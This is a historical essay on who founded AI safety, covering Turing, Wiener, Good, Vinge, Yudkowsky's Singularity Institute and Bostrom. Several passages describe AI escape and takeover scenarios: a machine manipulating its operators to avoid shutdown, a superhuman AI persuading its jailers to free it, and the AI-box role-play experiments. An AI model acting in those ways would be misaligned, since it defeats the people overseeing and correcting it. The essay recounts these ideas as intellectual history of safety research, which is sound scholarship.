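# Who Started AI Safety? The Part Played by Philosophers, Physicists, Donors and AI Researchers

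## What does it mean to ask who started AI safety?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, above all by escaping human control. The term covers technical research, a network of institutes, companies and donors, and an older worry that computing pioneers voiced in the 1950s and 1960s. Organisations devoted to AI safety appeared from 2000 onwards, and in the mid-2010s the worry reached the laboratories building the most advanced AI systems.

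People disagree about who deserves the credit or the blame for starting AI safety. Some histories begin with philosophers and internet writers who had never built an AI system, others with leading computer scientists or a few rich donors. The question has also become political. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini (2026) describe how Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety, while arguing against AI regulation.

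A good part of the disagreement comes from the name, which people use for different things.

### The warning, the movement and the field

The warning is the stated worry that AI may escape human control. The movement is the people and institutions that organised to act on that worry. The field is technical research on how to make AI systems safe.

The warning, the movement and the technical field can each have a different founder, even when they share an underlying idea, such as the intelligence explosion, in which a machine able to improve its own design would quickly leave human intelligence behind. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, gave the warning in 1965. He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The movement got its first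 organisation in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins. In 2016 Dario Amodei and other machine-learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which broke the large worry into five problems that an engineer could study, such as how to stop a system from earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) credits that paper with setting the field's early technical agenda.

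So a mathematician, a writer with two allies, and a team of machine-learning researchers can all claim to have come first.

Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, divide the history at roughly the same points. They find mostly speculation before 2000, then a period dominated by Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, then a surge of research and funding after 2014. But they count Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's writing as the beginning of *formal* work on the problem, because it drew on decision theory (the mathematics of rational choice) and probability. If they are right, the field is nearly as old as the movement and was started by the same people. Anyone who dates the field from *Concrete Problems* is using a different standard, which favours work on the machine-learning systems people were actually building. The choice between these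 dates depends on whether reasoning about an idealised agent, with no program to test, counts as technical research.

The field's boundaries are also unsettled. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that it should include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would bring in work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation. Under that definition, some of its founders never considered superintelligence, a mind far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI safety further back, to technology ethics and to the safety engineering of the 1980s, but dates the field's formal establishment to the mid-2010s and places its intellectual roots in the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

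Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that people in AI safety often use the name more narrowly, for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. The dispute over who started AI safety is almost entirely about the field in this narrower sense. They say it matters where the field's boundary is drawn because that affects whom the public and politicians treat as experts.

### Insiders and outsiders

In this report, an insider is someone whose work or training at the time was building or studying AI systems. An outsider is anyone else who took part, such as a philosopher, physicist, writer, entrepreneur or donor. Many people are easy to classify. Bostrom, for example, was an outsider, and Amodei was an insider. But some of the people who matter most to the story are borderline cases, and the boundary between the two groups has shifted over time.

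Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is the best example. He co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook, which some 1,200 universities had adopted by 2015. By 2013 he was speaking publicly about the risk, at a panel at a major AI conference. He is an AI researcher by any ordinary definition, yet some deep-learning researchers dismissed him as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", a label for the approaches that came before machine learning. Machine-learning systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Deep learning, which does this with many-layered neural networks, had begun its rapid rise in 2012. Its three best-known figures, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, played down the danger at the time.

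The answer therefore depends on which group is meant. AI researchers were among the early public voices, as Russell alone shows. The answer for machine-learning researchers depends on whether one accepts his critics' view of which field he belonged to. The engineers who were getting deep networks to work in 2013 were mostly not among the early voices, with exceptions such as Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

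Writers on both sides have defined "AI researcher" in ways that suited their case. Scott Alexander (2015), in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, quotes a *Popular Science* article that limited genuine AI researchers to "people who grapple with making systems that work at all" and reported that they were not worried. Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to the concern, instead chose people by professional standing. He included full professors with many highly cited papers and respected scientists at large companies, provided they worked in AI and machine learning and had made strong statements about extreme risk or a near-term "singularity", the point at which machines advance beyond human understanding. Many people in the field meet these criteria, including some who expected machines to overtake humanity and looked forward to it rather than warning against it.

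Yudkowsky is hard to classify for another reason. He held no post in a university computer science department or an AI company, and most accounts treat him as an outsider. But he meant to build AI, and from 2000 to 2006 his institute's official purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Burden and colleagues call him a researcher, while other scholars call him a philosopher. He fits best among the outsiders, since in those years he mainly wrote about systems that did not exist.

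Careers blur the line further. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and said he feared that the companies were gambling with human survival. The press described him as an engineer who had become frightened by his own work. Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argued that Coxon had belonged to the effective altruism movement before he took either job. Goertzel is an AI developer and hostile to the movement, but Nolan and Forlini also report that many effective altruists went to work at the leading AI companies because they believed the technology was dangerous. By the definition above, Coxon was an insider when he resigned, whoever is right about his past. But the definition doesn't settle whether he was already worried when he took the jobs, which is often the more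 interesting question for a history of origins.

### The communities around the movement

Four names come up constantly, and people often run them together.

*Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, describes the AI safety work of 2000 to 2012 as closely tied to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits.

The rationalist community is a network of people interested in how to reason well and in the risk from AI. It grew up around two blogs, Overcoming Bias, which Robin Hanson started in 2006, and LessWrong, which grew out of Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes LessWrong as a gathering place for many researchers in alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

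Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes one of its founders, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, who describes the aim as working out "how to maximize the good with a given unit of resources". The movement goes back to 2009, when MacAskill and Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Much of the early giving went to causes such as malaria nets.

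Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. It gave some effective altruists a reason to put the prevention of human extinction, including extinction by AI, ahead of more immediate causes.

The order in which these groups arrived matters. Effective altruism is nine years younger than the Singularity Institute, so it cannot have started the movement, even if it contributed later. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* dates the big shift to 2016, when Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist funder (since renamed Coefficient Giving), made AI safety a priority. Some critics group the communities together. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for example, follows Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in treating all four, along with three related futurist currents, as one bundle of ideologies. This grouping reflects a real overlap in people and ideas but hides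 who came first.

### Four accounts of the origin

In the simplest account, outsiders started AI safety. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Technical researchers came later in this account, when *Concrete Problems* turned the philosophers' concerns into a research agenda.

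In his 2015 essay, Alexander gives the opposite account, in which AI researchers, including some of the field's leaders, raised the issue "from the very beginning". His list starts with Stuart Russell, continues with other professors and company scientists of the time, and ends with Turing and Good.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture, argues that donors built the AI safety movement. According to Eva Roytburg's 2025 *Fortune* article, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Weiss-Blatt traces more than $1 billion to a small circle of philanthropists and concludes that the movement is top-down and has no grassroots.

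According to Ahmed and colleagues' *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk merged into a single community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because they are partly about different things. Alexander's 2015 essay, for example, is about who gave the warning. In a later post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that AI safety started as "the hobbyhorse of a few weird transhumanists in the early 2000s". That remark fits the movement, so it doesn't contradict the essay.

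The evidence behind the accounts is uneven too. Roytburg and Miller state their origin story in a few lines of background, and their data on who wrote conference papers together between 2020 and 2025 cannot show who had an idea in 2000. Weiss-Blatt's funding figures are evidence about the field's growth more than its beginnings. Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* counts half a billion dollars from effective altruism since 2014, when the Singularity Institute was already fourteen years old. Dates alone don't rule out the donor account, however, because the institute's circle had earlier donors, including the investor Peter Thiel and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

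The remaining disagreements are mostly about cause and effect. Yudkowsky and Bostrom may have needed Good's warning to have anything to organise around, or they may have reached the same concern without it. The questions in the first technical agendas may have come from the movement or from problems researchers met in their own systems. The field might still have developed without funding, but more slowly.

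### Timeline

Most of these dates come from *Timeline of AI safety*.

- 1951: Alan Turing says that people should at some stage expect machines to take control.
- 1960: Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, publishes "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation".
- 1965: I. J. Good describes the intelligence explosion.
- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute.
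- 2005: Nick Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- 2008: Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor, publishes "The Basic AI Drives".
- 2014: Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence*.
- 2015: Researchers and public figures meet in Puerto Rico to discuss the future of AI; OpenAI opens with backing from Elon Musk and Sam Altman.
- 2016: Amodei and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*; Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area.
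- 2021: Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic.
- 2022: The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses, and with it a large source of AI safety grants; OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 2023: Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- 2026: Trump administration officials publicly attack effective altruism over AI.

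## Did the founders of computing and AI fear losing control of it?

The fear that machines might displace people is older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a young Englishman living in New Zealand, published a letter, "Darwin Among the Machines", in a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. Taylor and Dorin trace the letter to his reading of *Origin of Species* a few years earlier. Butler concluded from the rapid development of machinery that people were creating their own successors, and he called for "war to the death" against every machine. In a chapter of George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), the narrator imagines machines that repair and reproduce themselves until they crowd humanity out. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers kill everyone but one man.

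These writers worked before there were any thinking machines, but the people who built the first computers had read some of their work. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both mentioned Butler.

### Turing on the radio

Turing gave two BBC radio talks on thinking machines in 1951, and later writers have mixed them up. His remark about machines taking control comes from *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the Manchester discussion programme *The '51 Society*. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Scott Alexander attributes it to "Can Digital Machines Think?". He apparently means the other talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", which the BBC first aired on 15 May.

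Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, prints the two passages side by side. In the "Heretical Theory" talk, Turing argued that if thinking machines are possible, they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". At some stage, he concluded, we should expect them to take control, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". *Erewhon* is a satirical novel of 1872 in which Butler reused his ideas about machines. Alexander's quotation stops just before the reference to *Erewhon*, so his readers don't learn that Turing was pointing to a satire.

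The May talk is closer to a warning. Turing said people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought we would still feel "greatly humbled" as a species. If the danger came at all, he expected it within the next thousand years. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

Gonçalves reads Turing's talks as satire with a serious purpose, not as a warning. He thinks Turing was mocking intellectuals who guarded their own status, and hoped that learning machines would turn them into ordinary citizens and help spread power more widely. The lines leading up to the machines' takeover give this reading some support, since they make fun of intellectuals "afraid of being put out of a job". If Gonçalves is right, Turing expected people to lose control and didn't much mind. Either way, a founder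 of computing had publicly raised the possibility of losing control by 1951, but neither passage suggests doing anything to prevent it, beyond the remark about the power supply.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener did mean to warn people. He was an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949 the *New York Times* asked him what the coming machine age would be like. He replied with an essay, *The Machine Age*, in which he predicted that machines would do what we ask and not what we ought to ask, a line quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. He also worried about machines that learn, and in a passage that Vice reproduces, he called each degree of independence we give a machine "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes".

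The newspaper never ran the essay. According to Monoskop's *Norbert Wiener*, it lay in the MIT archives until Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, found it in December 2012. It therefore can't have influenced anyone who founded an AI safety organisation before then, although Wiener made similar points in his published books.

Wiener gave the fullest argument in a lecture to American scientists in December 1959, which *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began by disputing the popular reassurance that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His counterexample was a checkers program from IBM. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by giving fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces gained and how freely the pieces can move. A learning program also reviews its past games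 and adjusts the weights to fit the ones it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat the person who had written it.

He then argued that even if people can understand a machine in principle, it may act too fast for them to work out what it is doing before it has finished. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner could go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

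In hindsight, the most influential part of Wiener's argument is about the purposes we give machines. He expected armies to use war games to train machines for nuclear war, because nobody could get enough experience of the real thing. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation. He compared this to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener argued that before starting a machine we can't interrupt, we should check whether "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

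None of this requires a machine smarter than people. Wiener thought the brain would remain better at some level of reasoning for a long time. But he also compared more capable machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent and obedient, he argued, but a slave can't be completely both. He thought the takeover Butler had foreseen would come closer as machines improved.

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer and a pioneer of machine learning, published a refutation of Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. Wiener hadn't named who wrote the checkers program, but it was almost certainly Samuel. In the refutation's central passage, reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the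 programmer laid down.

Samuel's argument doesn't answer Wiener's main point. The bottle factory has no will of its own, and it ruins its owner by carrying out his instructions. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" even allow for this problem, because a harmful step can follow correctly from a badly chosen goal. His argument works better against the comparison with slaves, which suggests a machine with wishes of its own.

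Samuel held to his view for two decades. Samuel (1962) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In March 1981, Samuel (1981) drafted comments on an older Wiener paper for the mathematician P. R. Masani. Computers had by then outgrown many of the limits Wiener had expected. Samuel called Wiener's later concern an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and thought events had shown it to be largely unjustified.

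In the first public argument about controlling learning machines, Wiener, a mathematician, gave the warning, and the engineer with a working program rejected it. This gives some support to the view that AI safety came from people who did not work directly on the machines. But Wiener had spent years on the theory of automatic control, so in a broad sense he was an insider too.

### Good's intelligence explosion

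I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, was a statistician who had helped to build and run early code-breaking computers. Around 1960, IBM asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognise simple patterns. His best-known statement about AI dates from 1965, but *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a history of arguments about AI risk by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, includes a passage from 1959 in which Good already describes the "explosion" (lukeprog, 2012). Good thought it might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

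The 1965 version goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
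5. People would never need to invent anything else, provided that the first such machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The fourth step is the weak point. A better designer than the people who built the first machine could presumably improve on it, but an explosion also requires the machines to get better at finding improvements at least as fast as the improvements get harder to find. Good simply said that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He also needed a reason to think anyone would build an ultraintelligent machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had joked that it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if a machine could match a person, one that cost twice as much could probably far surpass a person.

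The condition at the end is odd because it requires the machine to explain how to control it, so the machine must already be cooperative before anyone has learned how to make it so. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the passage nearly always leave this condition out. Alexander left it out too, although he was citing Good as an early figure in the debate about AI risk and the condition is the only part of the passage about risk.

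Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He then set out a theory of how the brain works, as a guide to building one. He wanted the machine built, and the paper as a whole was not a warning. He thought it would probably be built before 2000.

Good became more worried over time. In 1970 he explained why people couldn't rely on switching off the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He called for an association to study the problem and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. In 1998 he wrote a biographical note for an award ceremony, but nobody read it aloud. In it he said that "survival" in his old opening sentence should perhaps become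 "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people were behaving like lemmings. Barrat got the note from Good's former assistant after Good died.

### Weizenbaum and Vinge

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had a different complaint. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and it disturbed him that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should not hand some jobs, such as a judge's or a therapist's, to computers, even if computers can do them. He feared that people would give up their own judgement, which can happen even when a machine works exactly as intended. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, had already listed this fear as one of three common ones about computers, along with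 mass unemployment and machines so clever that they would humiliate us. Weizenbaum was as much an insider as anyone in this history, but his argument is closer to today's debates about automated decisions than to the fear of superintelligence.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer, brought Good's idea to a new audience in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He quoted Good's passage on the intelligence explosion and John von Neumann, who had spoken of technological progress approaching a "singularity". Vinge was much gloomier than Good had been in 1965. He thought that confining a superhuman machine was hopeless, because a prisoner locked in a house by people who think a million times more slowly could surely, within a few years of the prisoner's time, come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set the prisoner free. Burden and colleagues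 note that he also listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible results.

### Why no research followed

By 1970, the main arguments had appeared in places where scientists could find them, including *Science*, but they led to no institute or research programme for thirty years.

One explanation is that there was nothing to study. In 1964 the best chess program played like an advanced novice. Two researchers quoted by Burck compared their field to explorers at the edge of a continent, and said they had so far "tested our axes on twigs". Samuel came close to Good's premise when he told Burck that programs would one day design more powerful machines, but he thought people would have to show them how first. He admitted that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently, but thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the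 same night. Burck added an estimate that the parts alone would cost more than $1 quintillion, although the figures he gave for neurons, connections and prices come to only about $10 billion.

But many leading researchers didn't think human-level AI was far away. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he stood by that in 1964. Marvin Minsky expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. If they had been worried, these forecasts would have given them good reason to start work on the problem at once, but mostly they were looking forward to human-level AI. Expecting powerful AI soon was evidently not enough to make researchers work on safety.

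The warnings also gave researchers little to work on. Wiener told people to be sure of their purposes and to use their imagination, which was good advice but not a research problem. Good came closer to one when he demanded that the machines should aim to serve people, but by 1982 he suggested that we might build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems of ethics. His proposed association never became an active organization, and he remained a statistician. It appears that nobody cited his 1970 paper for its discussion of superintelligence until 2012.

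### Did the later movement inherit the argument?

Some writers treat these texts as the direct source of today's concern. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces the idea of existential risk from AI to the early days of cybernetics, relying mainly on Wiener's 1960 essay. Freethink also presents Wiener as the original alarmist. His concerns do resemble the movement's, but that doesn't show that anyone in the movement got the idea from him.

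Better evidence that a later author got the argument from an earlier text would be a citation in the work where they first made the argument, or their own account of having read the text before then. If they cited it only later, and especially if they were surprised to find it, that would suggest they had reached the idea on their own or by another route. A missing citation is weaker evidence of this, because people forget where they got their ideas and internet writers often don't cite anything.

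By this test, later thinkers inherited the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good. Vinge quoted Good, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has said that reading Vinge as a teenager led him to his work. In *History of AI Risk Thought*, a summary for the movement's own readers, pedrochaves also credits Vinge with starting the modern era of the subject, partly through the discussions he prompted on the Extropians mailing list. Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom both took part in that transhumanist forum. Yudkowsky was citing Good directly by 2008, and the 2010 edition of Stuart Russell's textbook and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) both quoted Good.

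Later writers on AI risk seem not to have learned Wiener's argument about purposes from him. Muehlhauser's 2012 history, which runs from Butler through Čapek, Turing and Good to Vinge, omits Wiener. Its entry on machines that follow their instructions with terrible results cites a 1947 science-fiction story instead. One LessWrong user, in the post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, reported being "struck by the strong overlap" between Wiener's essay and two of Yudkowsky's earlier pieces, which suggests that the user had not learned the argument from Wiener. Russell also seems to have learned it from others. In a passage from before 2015 that Alexander quotes, he credited Steve Omohundro and Bostrom with identifying the danger of misaligned goals. He was quoting Wiener by 2019, in his book *Human Compatible*.

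The most likely explanation for the overlap is that everyone had read the same stories. Wiener built his case on genies, the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw. One of the two Yudkowsky pieces in the LessWrong comparison, "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", is also about a genie. Two people who think hard about wishes that go wrong can reach the same conclusion without reading each other. The idea may also have come through Minsky, who by 1984 had become worried that we would struggle to tell machines what we really want. He said so in an afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names*, where a future member of the movement might well have seen it.

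Muehlhauser's remarks suggest that by 2012 the movement was reading the old literature as history. When a reader asked whether the project had been worth the time, he said there had always been a remote chance of finding a good idea he hadn't seen elsewhere, but he hadn't found one. He also hoped the history would show how often people reach these conclusions independently.

Inferring influence from similar ideas can easily go wrong, even in Good's case. pedrochaves suggests that Good based the intelligence explosion on von Neumann's ideas about machines that build more complex machines. But in a 1996 interview that Barrat cites, Good said his work on neural networks moved him to write the essay.

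The Extropians archive could still settle whether Yudkowsky and Bostrom developed their ideas independently of Wiener. Much of the archive from 1996 onwards is public, and it covers the years when they were working out those ideas. If either of them discussed Wiener's essay there before 2001, when Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, the case for independent discovery would be much weaker.

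## Who first made the danger a full-time cause?

The Extropians mailing list started in 1991. Its members were libertarian transhumanists with high hopes for technology. *a double feature on the extropians* names the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Yudkowsky and Bostrom among them. They often discussed superintelligence. In a debate preserved in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), the programmer Hal Finney suggested that even if people were like ants compared with such minds, they might still predict some of the minds' behaviour, as ants can predict some of ours. The later case for worrying about AI depends on this kind of reasoning, because it uses general principles to predict how a machine that nobody has built would behave.

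Some members wanted to do more than talk. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced a smaller list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He noted complaints that the Extropians rarely discussed what to do now and that none of the people talking had the resources to do it. He planned to vet every applicant, though he expected to relax the standards for "any random millionaire" who was interested. With brief exceptions, he ruled out discussing ethics or whether a future was desirable in principle.

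### A race to build superintelligence

Yudkowsky was 19 at the time. On New Year's Day 2000 he posted *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a long strategy document about preventing human extinction, to the Extropians and two other mailing lists. In it he named nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, as the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He thought the best protection was to build a superintelligence first.

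Yudkowsky's plan was to write a "seed AI", a program that would begin less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. Volunteers would write the core software in the open. Companies would adopt it as a cheap aid to programming, and the resulting industry would improve it further. He wanted to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He told supporters to prepare to fight or evade any regulation of AI. His institute now holds that the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop AI development altogether.

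The Singularity Institute opened in July 2000. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins supported Yudkowsky's $24,000-a-year research fellowship and gave him free housing on property they owned. When the institute gained tax-exempt status in 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the Singularity.

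Yudkowsky was extremely confident. Two months before the institute opened, he launched a design document, and his announcement, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000), included the line "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." In 2001 the institute began developing a programming language called Flare for building such an AI. It cancelled the project in 2003, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

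Much of the discussion took place on SL4, a mailing list that opened in February 2000. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale for how startling an idea about the future is. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one, where moderators preferred advanced topics to the basics. In 2002 he tested Vinge's claim that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He played the AI and tried to talk another person, the gatekeeper, into letting it out. He succeeded twice that year and again in 2005. The results are weak evidence about anything except his own persuasiveness, because he kept the conversations secret.

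### When did the institute turn to preventing harm?

Burden and colleagues say it is unclear when the institute stopped trying to speed up the development of advanced AI and began to focus on safety, but the surviving documents narrow down the date considerably.

By June 2001 Yudkowsky already thought AI safety was important, and wrote in the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) that the future of humanity was at stake. But he was fairly relaxed about the ways AI might go wrong. He considered a sceptic's story in which an AI, asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, exterminates humanity in the process of turning the solar system into computing equipment. He answered that the story has force because everyone who hears it knows the outcome is unfriendly. He thought the problem might disappear if engineers could build an AI that fully understood how people make that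 judgement.

Yudkowsky dated his real change of mind to late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), and described how it happened in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), a post from the same series. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and for an unfinished science-fiction story he had imagined a physical effect that forced a particular outcome without any thought. He noticed that all three restrict the future to a narrow range of possibilities. In an AI, the machinery that steers towards an outcome is separate from the description of that outcome. A builder could therefore give the same machine any goal, and nothing in the machinery would correct a bad one. Yudkowsky looked again at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and filled its surroundings with useless tools, such as "computers without programs to run".

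These are memories from six years later, and Yudkowsky admitted he wasn't sure of the order of events or even the year. But in his account, the insight came after a reader criticised a paper he had announced in draft in April 2002, so it can't have come before then. One commenter remembered the change happening about a year earlier, but he also recalled his relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out, so he was probably thinking of Yudkowsky's first, milder concern.

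The institute changed more slowly than its founder. In a 2024 account of its history, MIRI says it had assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality, and shifted its focus to alignment "around 2003". But in April 2004 a blogger still quoted it as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity", in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004). An encyclopedia entry, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, dates the change to 2005. The institute kept the same official purpose on its tax forms until 2007, when it changed it to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI.

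Most likely, Yudkowsky changed his mind in the second half of 2002, the research followed in 2003, and the institute took several years to update its description of itself. It kept its ambition to build a superintelligence, and even the mission it adopted in 2013 allowed it to create one with humane goals "as necessary". But Yudkowsky had decided that he must first learn how to make such a machine safe.

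MIRI says it was the first organisation to treat the alignment of superintelligence as a technical problem. *Timeline of AI safety* lists no earlier candidate. Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had published a famous warning about AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering in *Wired* in April 2000, but he didn't start an institute. So Yudkowsky was the first person to draw a salary for this work. He was writing about how to make AI safe by 2001, and by 2003 he was treating AI as likely to be deadly.

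### Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom took an academic route. He studied physics and computational neuroscience before completing a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics in 2000. He also helped organise the transhumanist movement, but he never worked as an AI researcher.

In "Existential Risks" (2002), Nick Bostrom set out the idea of existential risk, and his examples included a badly programmed superintelligence, nuclear war and the misuse of nanotechnology. He argued that people have to work on such risks in advance. They can't rely on trial and error, as they do with most new technologies, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. I. J. Good had made a similar point in 1970, saying that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine made it worth discussing early, given the size of the consequences. Good had argued only about machines,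 but Bostrom created a general category, which let people with no particular interest in AI see it as one of several threats to compare.

In 2005 Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, with money from the technology writer James Martin. The institute studied existential threats from AI and other large questions about humanity's prospects until Oxford closed it in 2024. Bostrom and Yudkowsky worked closely together. Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited, and Bostrom sat on the Singularity Institute's advisory board, according to a post titled *everything-list and the Singularity*.

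### What they added to the old warnings

Neither Wiener nor Good had explained how to give a machine the right purpose. Yudkowsky tried to turn their advice into an engineering specification with Friendly AI, his term for AI systems that make plans in the real world and act in ways that benefit people without harming them.

He also held that a solution must not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since a machine that keeps improving will eventually outgrow both. The designer should also assume that nobody can restrain the machine by force, which leaves only its goals to work on. But a fixed list of goals would preserve whatever mistakes the programmers made, so Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act well even if every programmer was wrong about what acting well meant. In his design, which Burden and colleagues summarise, the AI's main goal is to become friendlier, and it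 keeps revising its idea of friendliness as it gains experience.

He illustrated this with a planet where two factions fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. The factions disagree only about a fact, so the example doesn't show what to do when people want different things.

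Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should carry out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would act where these improved wishes agree. The proposal is meant to prevent a few programmers from imposing their own values on everyone, and to prevent a machine from permanently locking in today's moral errors. It resembles Good's idea of asking the machine to solve ethics, but Yudkowsky saw that the builders must still specify whose wishes count and how to extrapolate them. He left much of that open. Burden and colleagues ask, for instance, how much agreement would be enough, and they describe the idea as a design philosophy rather than a blueprint.

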